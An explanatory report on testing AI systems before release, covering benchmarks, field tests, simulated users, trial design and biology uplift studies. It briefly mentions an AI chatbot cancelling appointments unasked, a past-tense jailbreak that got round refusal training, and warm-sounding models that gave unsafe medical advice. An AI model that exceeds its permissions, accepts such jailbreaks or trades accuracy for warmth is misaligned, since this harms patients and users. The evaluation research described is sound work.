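# Testing AI systems with people and simulations before release: methods, ethics and predictive value

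## What does testing with people and simulations add before release?

Developers, and sometimes outside evaluators, test AI systems before public release to find out how they will behave. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, but most leave out the people who will use the system. Other tests involve those people, simulate them, or imitate the conditions in which the system will work.

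Suppose a company plans to release a health-advice chatbot next month, and the chatbot answers 95% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. It could still give wrong advice, such as suggesting an antacid to a man who describes his chest pain vaguely, as patients do. A patient could misunderstand good advice and take four tablets at once after being told to take "up to four tablets a day". A lonely user could come to depend on the chatbot over several months and put off seeing a doctor. If the chatbot has access to a clinic's booking system, it could also cancel an appointment without being asked.

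The exam score is relevant only to the wrong advice, and only partly, because exam questions already pick out the relevant facts. A score can also stay the same while behaviour gets worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than more reliable models with similar benchmark scores. The errors included unsafe medical advice.

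One limitation of benchmarks is that they mostly leave out a system's effects on its users. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that a scorer can identify a toxic sentence without knowing anything about its reader, whereas manipulation and over-reliance are effects on the reader. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reviews eleven benchmarks and gives only one any credit for measuring whether users can steer how the system goes about a task.

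People also phrase the same worry in different ways, skim the answer, and use the tool for things its makers never planned. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variation "user entropy" and criticise model-centred tests for treating it as noise. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives some idea of how much it can matter. The pilot tested applications with fixed prompts and with realistic use by human testers, and annotators then labelled the dialogues on a scale where 10 is the riskiest. An application that answered questions about television series scored 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 3.58 with the human testers, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.56. The fixed prompts therefore made the first application look safer than it was in use and the second look riskier. The television task had only three fixed prompts,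 though, so its gap may owe as much to the small number of prompts as to the absence of people.

### Four kinds of test

What a test can find depends on which parts of it are real.

| Test | People | AI system | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching people use the system | Real | Real | Everyday use or a realistic task |
| Planting errors | Real | Real or imitated, with faults added on purpose | A realistic task |
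| Simulating the users | Language models playing people | Real | An invented conversation |
| Simulating the setting | None present | Real | An invented scenario or a replayed conversation |

To study real use of the health chatbot, testers could recruit 300 patients, give a randomly chosen half the chatbot, and compare what the two groups decide to do about their symptoms. They could also just observe patients using it. NIST expects such field testing to reveal what content people saw, whether the system helped or harmed them, how often, and which people it affected. It can also reveal misunderstandings that no one thought to look for. Red teaming, in which people attack the system, also uses real people, but an attacker's success rate poorly predicts what happens to ordinary patients.

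A planted error is a fault that researchers put into a system's output to see whether people notice. The company might put a wrong dose into one answer in ten and count how many of the nurses reviewing the answers catch it. This measures how well the nurses catch errors, but not how often the chatbot gets doses wrong by itself. A review process that catches obvious mistakes may also miss the subtle ones a capable model makes.

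With simulated users, a company can instruct a language model to play the worried parent of a feverish child and run a thousand versions of the conversation overnight, without involving a sick child. But the language model invents the parent's confusions, and nobody knows in advance how closely they match those of a tired human. Ibrahim and colleagues classify a simulation as interactive if it captures how a conversation develops and its makers have checked the effects on real users. They classify a study in which people rate single answers as static, even though people take part.

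The last row of the table covers two different techniques. In a staged scenario, testers invent a situation that gives the model an opportunity or a motive to misbehave. For example, they might give a chatbot a fake booking system and an instruction to reduce missed appointments, then check whether it cancels the bookings of patients who often fail to turn up. A deployment simulation uses real situations instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the candidate model (the one under test for release) write the next reply. They then count the misbehaviour in these replies, which are never sent to users.

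### Unintended behaviour, foreseen and unforeseen

Unintended behaviour here means anything an AI system does that its developers did not design or want, whether or not they foresaw it. The cancelled appointment is a clear example. Unintended behaviour is defined by the developers' intentions, so it differs from misuse, where a user sets out to do harm and the system helps.

A chatbot can also cause harm while behaving as intended, or misbehave without harming anyone. If the patient misreads a correct dose and gets hurt, the chatbot has still done what its developers wanted. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a public-service chatbot whose accurate answers come in a format that people with disabilities cannot use. Conversely, a chatbot might invent a reference that no one relies on. Testing only for misbehaviour by the model will miss the misread dose and the inaccessible answers, while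 testing only for harm to users will miss the invented reference until someone relies on it.

The company has foreseen some harms and can measure them. For example, it knows that chatbots get drug doses wrong, so it can ask its chatbot a few thousand dosing questions and have pharmacists mark the replies.

The company has foreseen other failures but cannot expect to observe them in testing, because they are too rare or because provoking them would be too dangerous. Suppose the chatbot gives potentially fatal advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If each conversation has the same probability *p* of this failure, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 1% for a test of 1,000 conversations. Over a million conversations after release, at least one failure is practically certain, and the company should expect about ten. If a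 test of 1,000 conversations shows no such failures, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

Developers can learn somewhat more about rare behaviours from near misses, where the model gives a harmless answer but could have shown the unwanted behaviour on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the sample to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. Of its misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, and developers have to name the behaviour before they can forecast it.

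Testing with people and simulations can reveal harms that nobody thought of. A list of test questions covers only the harms its writers imagined. Bengio and colleagues give an example from safety testing, where putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round some models' training to refuse it. A partial remedy is to collect varied behaviour and look through it without a fixed list. NIST asked its red-teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario they were working on. Williams and colleagues run an automated audit over their simulated replies to search for new kinds of misbehaviour before estimating how often the known kinds occur. Both methods can still miss a harm that takes weeks to develop, or one that the auditor does not recognise as a harm.

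### Four questions about a result

Suppose the company has run its trial with 300 patients, and those with the chatbot did better. Researchers usually divide the question of how much to conclude from such a result into several kinds of validity.

A study has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. If the company says "safer decisions" but has counted correct answers to a quiz about symptoms, it has measured knowledge, not decisions. The gap between claim and measurement is widest for slow and personal effects. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) acknowledges that passing a test of supporting users' agency does not mean a model has made anyone less dependent or healthier.

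A study has internal validity if it has identified a true cause. If the patients had chosen whether to use the chatbot, those who chose it might have been younger and fitter, and would have done better anyway. Random assignment deals with that problem, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats specific to AI, such as members of the comparison group quietly using a different chatbot, or a model update halfway through the study. Tests without a comparison group need a looser definition of internal validity. Under the definition in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), the evidence must support the stated interpretation within the setting studied. A simulated-user test would fail to meet this definition if the model grading the replies gave high marks for a reassuring tone.

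External validity is whether a result holds outside the study. The 300 patients may have been students with minor complaints doing a well-defined task, while the chatbot's users will include frightened people in the middle of the night. The chatbot may also be running on a newer model by the time they use it.

Predictive validity is how closely a test result matches what later happens in real use. It overlaps with external validity, but the company can check it after release. For example, a company might predict two dangerous replies per 10,000 conversations, release the chatbot, and count how many occur. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as one form of a broader test of whether a score agrees with some outside criterion. Replies must be graded the same way before and after release, which is why Williams and colleagues freeze their grading instructions before release and apply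 them unchanged to real traffic.

Some properties have no agreed measure to compare test results with. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves this kind of validity out of its review for that reason. The health company has a milder version of the problem, because it can count bad replies in its logs but will rarely learn that a user stayed at home and got worse.

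Strength on one of these does not make up for weakness on another. A perfectly randomised trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

### How often, and how bad

A misbehaviour rate is the share of conversations or tasks in which a defined kind of misbehaviour occurs. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences are, so a misbehaviour rate alone does not measure risk.

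Suppose the chatbot sends people to a doctor unnecessarily in one conversation out of 50, and tells someone on a blood thinner to double the dose in one out of 200,000. Over a million conversations, that makes 20,000 unnecessary visits and five people in danger of a serious bleed. Most doctors would worry more about the five people, even though a table of rates would rank the unnecessary visits far higher.

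To estimate how often an AI system fails, testers need a representative sample of ordinary use, most of which will be uneventful. To find out how bad its failures can get, they need stress tests with hostile users and contrived emergencies, but the share of failures they find then reflects how hard they looked. Williams and colleagues propose deployment simulation for estimating rates and keep stress tests for rare and severe cases. It is a mistake to read a stress test as a forecast, or to take a low average rate as proof that nothing terrible can happen.

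The measured rate of harm also depends on whether testers count users or conversations. If one user in 1,000 becomes dependent on the chatbot, the harm may be spread across several hundred conversations that each look fine, so the rate per conversation would be zero.

### Why not simply make every test realistic?

The most realistic way to test whether a chatbot mishandles vague complaints of chest pain is to let people with chest pain use it and see whether they go to hospital when they should. Any decent company would have a doctor standing by, which makes the test somewhat less realistic. The company could instead ask healthy volunteers to act out the symptoms, but they would learn from the script which symptoms matter, and real patients often don't know what to mention.

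The central tension in this kind of testing is that more realistic tests can do more harm to the people involved. A planted error, such as a wrong dose, is only useful if it is believable, but a participant may then remember that dose after the study. Connecting the chatbot to a live booking system shows how it actually uses one, but its actions may affect patients who have never heard of the experiment. This is why research on people has rules on consent and ethics review, which reduce the danger but don't remove the conflict between realism and safety.

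Testers often replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills, known as a proxy task. NIST's red-teamers tried to make applications reveal the plots of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Schwartz and Waters plan to use proxy tasks for high-stakes risks as well. This keeps participants safe, but results on the proxy may not carry over to the real risk. A model that reveals the ending of a sitcom may still withhold a recipe for nerve gas, and the reverse is also possible.

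Replaying old conversations handles the tension between realism and risk better than most methods. It tests the real system on real users' words, and the new reply can't hurt anyone because nobody receives it, although the people who wrote the original messages may object to their reuse. But the test ends at the reply, so it can't show whether a patient would have misread it or come back every night for the next six months.

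## How does a randomised trial measure what an AI system does to its users?

A randomised trial randomly gives some participants an AI system and compares their results with everyone else's. When the trial measures success at a task, AI researchers usually call it a human uplift study, although some of these studies find no improvement. Researchers have used such trials to test whether chatbots help novices do laboratory work or help the public judge how urgent a symptom is.

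The health company could run such a trial with its 300 patients to find out whether its chatbot leads people into unsafe decisions.

### Setting up the trial

The company first needs a question narrow enough for one trial to answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template sentence for reporting the result, with blanks for the population, the AI system, the outcome, the comparison and the length of the study. For the chatbot, the question might be whether giving adults with a new symptom two weeks' access to it, rather than to the clinic's telephone advice line, changes the share who make an unsafe decision. The company also needs to define "unsafe", for example as staying at home when a doctor would have sent the patient to hospital. It can record other outcomes, like anxiety or the number of appointments, but it should name the main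 one in advance.

The patients deal with their own symptoms as they normally would, with a doctor on call. The guidelines recommend setting thresholds in advance for pausing or stopping a trial, and the company could set one for missed emergencies.

The control arm is the group that doesn't get the chatbot, and what it gets instead can reverse the result. Suppose 12% of patients make an unsafe decision with the chatbot, 15% with a web search and 7% with an advice line. The chatbot reduces unsafe decisions compared with a web search but increases them compared with the advice line. The guidelines recommend giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm, because a clearer screen could improve decisions by itself.

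Before assigning anyone, the company records each patient's age, health and experience with chatbots. It might then separate regular chatbot users from everyone else and have a computer assign a random half of each group to the chatbot, so that chance can't give one side far more experienced users. The staff who enrol patients should not know which assignment comes next, because a well-meaning receptionist might otherwise save the advice line for the most anxious people.

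The company also preregisters the trial by publishing its plan in a public registry before collecting data. This makes it harder to search the results for a flattering one. If a company tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

After two weeks, two doctors read each patient's record and judge whether the decision was unsafe. They see the records in random order, with every mention of the chatbot removed, so their opinion of AI can't affect the scores.

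The main analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares everyone by the arm they were assigned to, including patients who never opened the chatbot. Those who did open it may have been sicker or more careful, so comparing only them with the control arm would undo the randomisation. The guidelines also recommend checking whether more people drop out of one arm, which can be a sign of harm.

Suppose 18 of the 150 patients with the chatbot make an unsafe decision, and 11 of the 150 without it. The estimated effect is a rise of 4.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.3. The company could truthfully report "no significant increase", but the result is also compatible with the chatbot more than doubling the rate of unsafe decisions.

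### What the trial estimates

For a patient *i*, let *Y*<sub>i</sub>(1) be 1 if the patient would make an unsafe decision with the chatbot, and 0 otherwise. Let *Y*<sub>i</sub>(0) be the same thing without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on this patient is *Y*<sub>i</sub>(1) − *Y*<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe that difference, because the patient either had the chatbot that week or didn't. A trial estimates its average over all patients instead:

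average effect = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

where E stands for the average. If patients choose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, the difference between users and non-users is

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | users] + (E[*Y*(0) | users] − E[*Y*(0) | non-users])

The term in round brackets is the difference that would have existed without any chatbot. Suppose half the patients are keen on chatbots and are also better at judging symptoms, so that 4% of them would make an unsafe decision unaided, compared with 10% of the rest. If only the keen half uses the chatbot, it will appear to cut unsafe decisions by 6 percentage points even if it has no effect.

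The random draw is unrelated to how well anyone judges symptoms, so the term in brackets is zero on average and the difference between the arms estimates the average effect. Any one draw can still produce uneven arms, and the confidence interval allows for that.

The argument also assumes that every patient in the chatbot arm gets the same chatbot and that one patient's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome. AI trials often violate both assumptions.

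Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect. If the chatbot stops five patients in 100 from making an unsafe decision and leads another five to make one, the average effect is zero.

### How many people it takes

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each arm:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

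Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates of unsafe decisions in the two arms. The two *z* values depend on the error rates the researchers accept. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and aim for an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. The *z* values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

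To detect a rise in unsafe decisions from 7% to 22%, the company would need *n* = 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.1716) / 0.15², or about 80 people per arm. To detect a rise from 7% to 12%, it would need *n* = 7.85 × (0.0651 + 0.1056) / 0.05², or about 535 per arm. That smaller rise would mean 50,000 more unsafe decisions among a million patients, but a trial with 150 people per arm would detect it only about one time in three.

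*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new claims, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, because early studies set precedents in a young field. At that threshold, the two examples need about 140 and 910 people per arm. This caution makes sense in a trial testing for a benefit, but in a trial testing for harm, a stricter threshold without the extra participants makes it easier for a dangerous product to pass.

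### What goes wrong in practice

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from a project led by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. Only one of them worked at an AI company. Their studies ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people split equally between two arms and a base rate of 7%, a trial can reliably detect only a rise of about 19 percentage points or more. Trials that measure a score or a time instead of a yes-or-no outcome can often use fewer people.

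The researchers identified nine challenges from the interviews and rated how much each one stems from language models themselves. The only challenge to get the highest rating was that the model can change during a study.

One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around a model that could run code, then found that it refused more requests after the developer updated it. The earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms may still be valid, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same arm no longer get the same treatment. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study and to label every version of the model and its surrounding software.

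A company testing its own chatbot can easily keep the version fixed during a trial, while outside researchers need the developer's cooperation. In both cases, the fixed version still goes out of date. By the end of a three-month trial, the company may want to replace it with a newer model, and the trial will have produced good evidence only about the older one.

### When the control arm uses AI anyway

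Unlike control patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug, those in the chatbot trial can use a chatbot on their phones. Paskov and colleagues distinguish this contamination from spillover, where a patient in one arm tells a friend in the other what the chatbot said.

Contamination usually shrinks the measured effect. In a trial that looks for harm, this makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose the chatbot raises unsafe decisions from 7% to 22%, and a fifth of the control patients secretly use something equally harmful. The control arm's rate becomes 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 22% = 10%, and the measured effect drops from 15 percentage points to 12. The company would then need about 143 people per arm, instead of 83, to detect the effect.

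The interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the two arms apart, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without penalty. But participants with a restricted laptop can still use their phones, and supervision strict enough to cover both devices would make the study less like ordinary life. Paying people for good performance encourages effort but also gives participants in the control arm a reason to cheat.

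Some researchers also remove the cheats from the data. This is risky because people who cheat may be more determined than the rest, so removing them from one arm could make the two arms no longer comparable. Under the guidelines, the main analysis includes everyone, and researchers can report a correction alongside it. In the example, the company would divide the 12-point difference by 0.8, the difference in chatbot use between the arms (100% against 20%), and recover the 15 points. The correction is valid only if the company knows how many people cheated and if assignment affects decisions only through chatbot use.

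Spillover calls instead for assigning whole clinics to one arm or the other. Patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 30 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between them, the trial needs 1 + 29 × 0.02 = 1.58 times as many people as one that assigns patients individually.

### Expectations and skill

People talking to a chatbot know that they are, unlike participants in a drug trial, who can take a dummy pill without knowing it. Chatbot users' expectations therefore become part of the measured effect. A patient who trusts AI may feel reassured just by having it, while one in the control arm may feel disappointed to miss out and make less effort.

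Researchers can hide the assignments from the people who score and analyse the results, but patients will know whether they have a chatbot. Researchers can also ask patients beforehand how much they expect it to help and check whether the effect is larger among those who expect more, although those patients may differ in other ways. If the company wants to know what will happen when it releases the chatbot, the measured effect should include the effect of expectations, because real users will have them too. But expectations make it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the model. The company could instead give both arms a chatbot, one running the old model and one the new, without telling patients which they have. This blinds patients to the model, but it can't show whether they would be better off with no chatbot.

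Participants' skill with AI also varies a great deal. An interviewee from an AI company expected that someone who had never used generative AI would benefit little from it, but that the same person might benefit much more six months later. Researchers can address this by measuring skill before the trial, balancing it between the arms, training the participants, or adjusting for skill in the analysis.

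If the chatbot's real users won't be trained, a trial that trains its participants may not show how the chatbot will affect those users. Balancing the arms makes the comparison fair but doesn't show who benefits. To find out whether beginners and experienced users respond differently, the company has to compare two effects, each estimated from half the participants. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Detecting a difference as large as the main effect therefore takes about four times as many people, or more than 2,000 per arm for a 5-point difference. None of these remedies accounts for people getting better at using AI after the trial ends.

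### The other five challenges

The remaining challenges are more familiar from other fields, though AI makes some of them worse.

| Challenge | Example | Proposed remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing realistic tasks and measures | The patients have coughs and rashes, but no strokes | Shared libraries of tasks that experts have checked | Finding no harm in one kind of case doesn't rule it out in others |
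| Choosing the control arm | The advice line and a web search give opposite results | Agreed standards for control arms | The standards go out of date as search engines and other tools add AI |
| Recruiting the right people | Volunteers are healthier than the people most at risk | Studying staggered releases, in which some real users get the system earlier | The company has to cooperate, and users get the system before the results are in |
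| Documenting the study | A report leaves out how long participants had | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for approved readers | The public must trust people who have seen more than it has |
| Interpreting results across models and over time | A new model comes out before the results do | Shared tasks, clear baselines and several kinds of study | Every repeat needs a new group of participants |

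Recruitment is hardest when the people of interest are criminals, such as bioterrorists, because researchers cannot enrol them. Seven of the 16 studies dealt with worst-case misuse. Researchers studying such misuse use students or professionals as stand-ins, but these participants have different motives.

People can misread the results of even a well-run trial. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years' practice with the same model. A two-week trial measures how well they do today, but a decision about release often depends on how well they would do after those years of practice.

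Many of these remedies also appear among the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The guidelines rest on five principles: construct validity, internal validity, external validity, sound statistics, and enough openness for others to check and repeat the work. Repetition matters because, according to the paper, repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. By the paper's own account, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. They are also hard to meet, since a trial that met the 0.5% threshold and compared several groups of users could need thousands of participants, far more than the median of 110.

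### Watching people without a control arm

Field testing is less controlled than a randomised trial. *Reality Check* (2025) defines it as observing people as they use AI under semi-controlled conditions over several sessions.

NIST's ARIA pilot is an early example. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked. They then used the applications to learn about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip, stopping when they had what they needed. They also filled in a questionnaire on whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

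NIST had annotators examine 508 dialogues from all parts of the pilot. In the calibrated judgements, they found that an application had broken its rules in 49 of 267 cases, either by revealing something forbidden or by withholding something allowed. Some of the dialogues came from red-teamers who were trying to break the rules, so this is not a misbehaviour rate for ordinary use. In the uncalibrated judgements, annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 cases, which suggests that such rules are hard to apply.

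The testers and the annotators also disagreed. On the ten-point risk scale, one travel planner scored 1.67 from testers' answers and 3.06 from annotators' ratings of its field-test dialogues. Testers also rated a meal planner less risky than the annotators did, but a television application riskier. Perhaps people notice an unhelpful answer about a series they follow more easily than a mistake in a bus route. The gaps could also be noise, as *Branching Out* (2025) warns that the pilot's results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST has kept developing the approach and published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind in September 2026.

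FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation, is a plan to do something similar with thousands of people. As Schwartz and Waters describe it, remote participants will work through realistic scenarios and report what they did, including when they ignored the AI or gave up on it. Scripted chatbot sessions will cover the same scenarios, and people and a language model will score both sets of results by the same criteria. The differences between the two sets should show how much a scripted test misses. Their white paper describes the design but reports no results.

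Both projects can find problems that a trial with one main outcome would miss, but neither has a comparison group of similar people who don't use the AI. If 12% of field testers made an unsafe decision after using the health chatbot, the company would not know whether the chatbot had caused any of those decisions or prevented others.

### Why studies with people are rare

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their work with human participants, from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest, at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and access to participants at 1.8. Worries about careers and publication scored only about 1. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another said a purely computational paper cost under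 $1,000.

Researchers' attitudes are another reason, besides money. In the survey, researchers judged how useful different methods would be against risks such as skill loss and human extinction. Technical researchers favoured studies with people less than researchers who work on AI's social effects did. Some of their doubts are reasonable, since several interviewees said existing trials were badly designed, and one pointed out that developers update models too often to test every version on people. Other reasons had more to do with habit and status. One researcher's mentors opposed working with human subjects, and another feared that colleagues would take her less seriously as a theorist.

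Even so, researchers in every field the survey compared wanted to do more research with people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so their respondents may be keener on such research than the average AI researcher.

Companies and non-profits often have no ethics review board to approve a study. A policy manager at one non-profit avoids this problem by paying for student fellowships at universities, which have them.

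## How can help with dangerous work be tested safely?

The health company can test the risk directly by letting its patients decide what to do about a symptom, as long as a doctor stands by. Researchers who want to know whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon can't let anyone try to make one. They have to give people a safer task, then argue that the results are evidence of whether the model would help with the weapon.

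The main trials have been in biology, where AI models do well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A beginner could therefore get expert answers from o3, but nobody knew whether beginners would ask the right questions or manage to carry out the instructions they got.

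### What stands in for the weapon

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes what a good proxy task needs. Above all, it must be safe, even if a beginner mixes the wrong things together. It should also be so hard that almost nobody can do it without AI, because a task most people can already do leaves little room for improvement. It should resemble what an attacker would do, and have separate parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. The results should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

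The more realistic a test task is, the more dangerous the skill it teaches participants. Using harmless materials can reduce this risk. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, had novices make a virus that cannot replicate by itself. But in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its plain-language account of the trial, Active Site notes that this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Someone who can make it may not be able to make a more dangerous virus.

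Researchers also supply the laboratory and ingredients, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. That makes a trial easier than an attack, but a trial ends after a few days or weeks, while an attacker can keep trying for years.

The participants also stand in for real attackers, and volunteers paid by the hour have less reason to keep trying after repeated failures than someone with a cause. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered using pay to imitate an attacker's motivation, but worried that this would attract people who only wanted the money.

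Researchers often switch off a model's safeguards as well, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The result then describes the model at its most helpful, not the version the public gets. Researchers may also leave details out of the published account, since a full record of which advice worked would help people who want to cause harm. These omissions make the study harder for other scientists to check or repeat.

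### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran the largest trial of this kind from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science or engineering. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

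Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools on the other group's devices, and only four of its members later admitted to using AI. Participants handed in samples under code names, so the staff testing them didn't know which group each sample came from.

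Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues' one-sided test of the main comparison gave a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

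The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The gap was widest for growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates on that task narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but that comparison is weaker evidence because having AI may affect who keeps attending.

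Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate. A person who gets stuck early misses all the later steps, so the 22 results are not independent. But they suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Only nine people succeeded in the main comparison, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

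The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula in the previous section, it would have needed about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate.

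The result does count against a very large effect. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, the top of the confidence interval corresponds to about 17% with AI.

To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result suggests a modest benefit but doesn't establish one.

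An average can also hide the most capable people, who matter most because an attack may need only one of them. Only participants who had succeeded at growing cells could go on to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual figures were roughly twice as high for the AI group and three times as high for the internet group. Evidently some people were good at all three tasks, with or without AI.

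### What held the novices back

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what they were looking at.

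One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily put into words. Video conveys some of it, and text conveys less. If tacit knowledge was the main obstacle, better models would change little.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another obstacle in the participants' conversations and notebooks. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, looked at how participants chose the materials and method for the DNA task, a step that needs no manual skill. Of the 60 AI users who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones and went on to use them. Only 29 people ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

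The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count. People who planned well may also have been handier, so 41% could be too high for a typical novice. Still, wrong advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so repeating the trial with current models could produce quite different results.

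### Larger gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts without AI, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

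The study was less tightly controlled than Active Site's. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being assigned at random, and a few found some of the questions online. Zhang and colleagues left out any detail that could help someone misuse the findings, so readers cannot check much of what the tasks contained.

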